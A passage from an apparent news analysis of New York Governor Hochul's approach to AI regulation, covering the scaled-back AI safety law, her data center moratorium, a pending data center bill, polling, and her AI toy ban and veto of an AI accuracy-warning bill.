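The original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The deal cut these to $1 million and $3 million. It removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and it limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which brought the law closer to California's. Hochul kept the requirement to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the final law created a state office to oversee AI developers.

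A similar deal on data centers would keep the bill's name and some of its lasting rules, with a higher threshold and fewer duties for smaller sites. But Hochul has a stronger negotiating position this time and less reason to reach a deal, because she already has a data center moratorium and can keep it without signing anything. In 2025, New York had no AI safety law of this kind, so she needed the legislature's bill to get one.

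### Hochul's changing position

In January 2026, Hochul proposed requiring data centers to pay their fair share for power, but did not seek to stop them. In May, as lawmakers pushed for a pause, she told reporters that "we're not talking about a full-out moratorium here", as Campbell recalled it. On 3 June, the day before the bill passed, she said she would consider the one-year moratorium, knowing that "the status quo can't continue".

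She issued her own six weeks later. On CBS's *Face the Nation* she said she had changed her mind after talking to local governments, which lacked the clout to demand benefits, insist that companies supply their own power or refuse tax breaks. Her reasoning also supports the bill, because towns that are too weak to bargain need compulsory community programs more than the voluntary framework her administration published in September.

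The governor's staff said she chose an order because it was the fastest route, and that she was still working with the legislature (Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026)). She then promoted the pause heavily in her re-election campaign.

The two-to-one support for her pause in August's Siena poll suggests why, though it doesn't show whether voters would prefer the bill's version. In February, Marquette Law School asked a broader question in a Wisconsin poll, and 70 percent agreed that "the costs of the data centers outweigh the benefits", Semafor reported. NYPIRG, which campaigns for the bill, said Hochul's victory "proves New Yorkers are largely in opposition" to more AI data centers, according to WRVO. The election can't prove that, because voters had many other reasons to choose between her and Blakeman.

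In November Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots, so she is willing to put a moratorium into law. The same month she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and to possible conflicts with free speech protections, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously. Gonzalez was one of its sponsors, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it.

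The complaint about inflexibility also arises with data centers, though the free speech problem doesn't. Marzullo and the Building Congress both object that a statewide pause treats every project alike, and Hochul could use that reasoning to veto the bill or demand exemptions.

On 2 December, supporters rallied for the bill outside Governor Hochul's Manhattan office. In the organizers' notice, *Gov. Hochul*, Climate Families NY accused her of rushing the environmental review that would end her own moratorium. According to Dalban, the bill was still on its way to her that day. By 5 December, she had neither signed nor vetoed it, and no deal on amendments had been announced.

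Hochul's record makes an amended bill somewhat more likely than her signing the current text. A veto is also plausible, particularly if she offers a replacement. She has said she will propose more AI measures in her January State of the State address and has suggested that the state may act on the data center sales tax exemption in 2027. She could present new data center rules at the same time and keep the order's pause in place while the legislature considers them.
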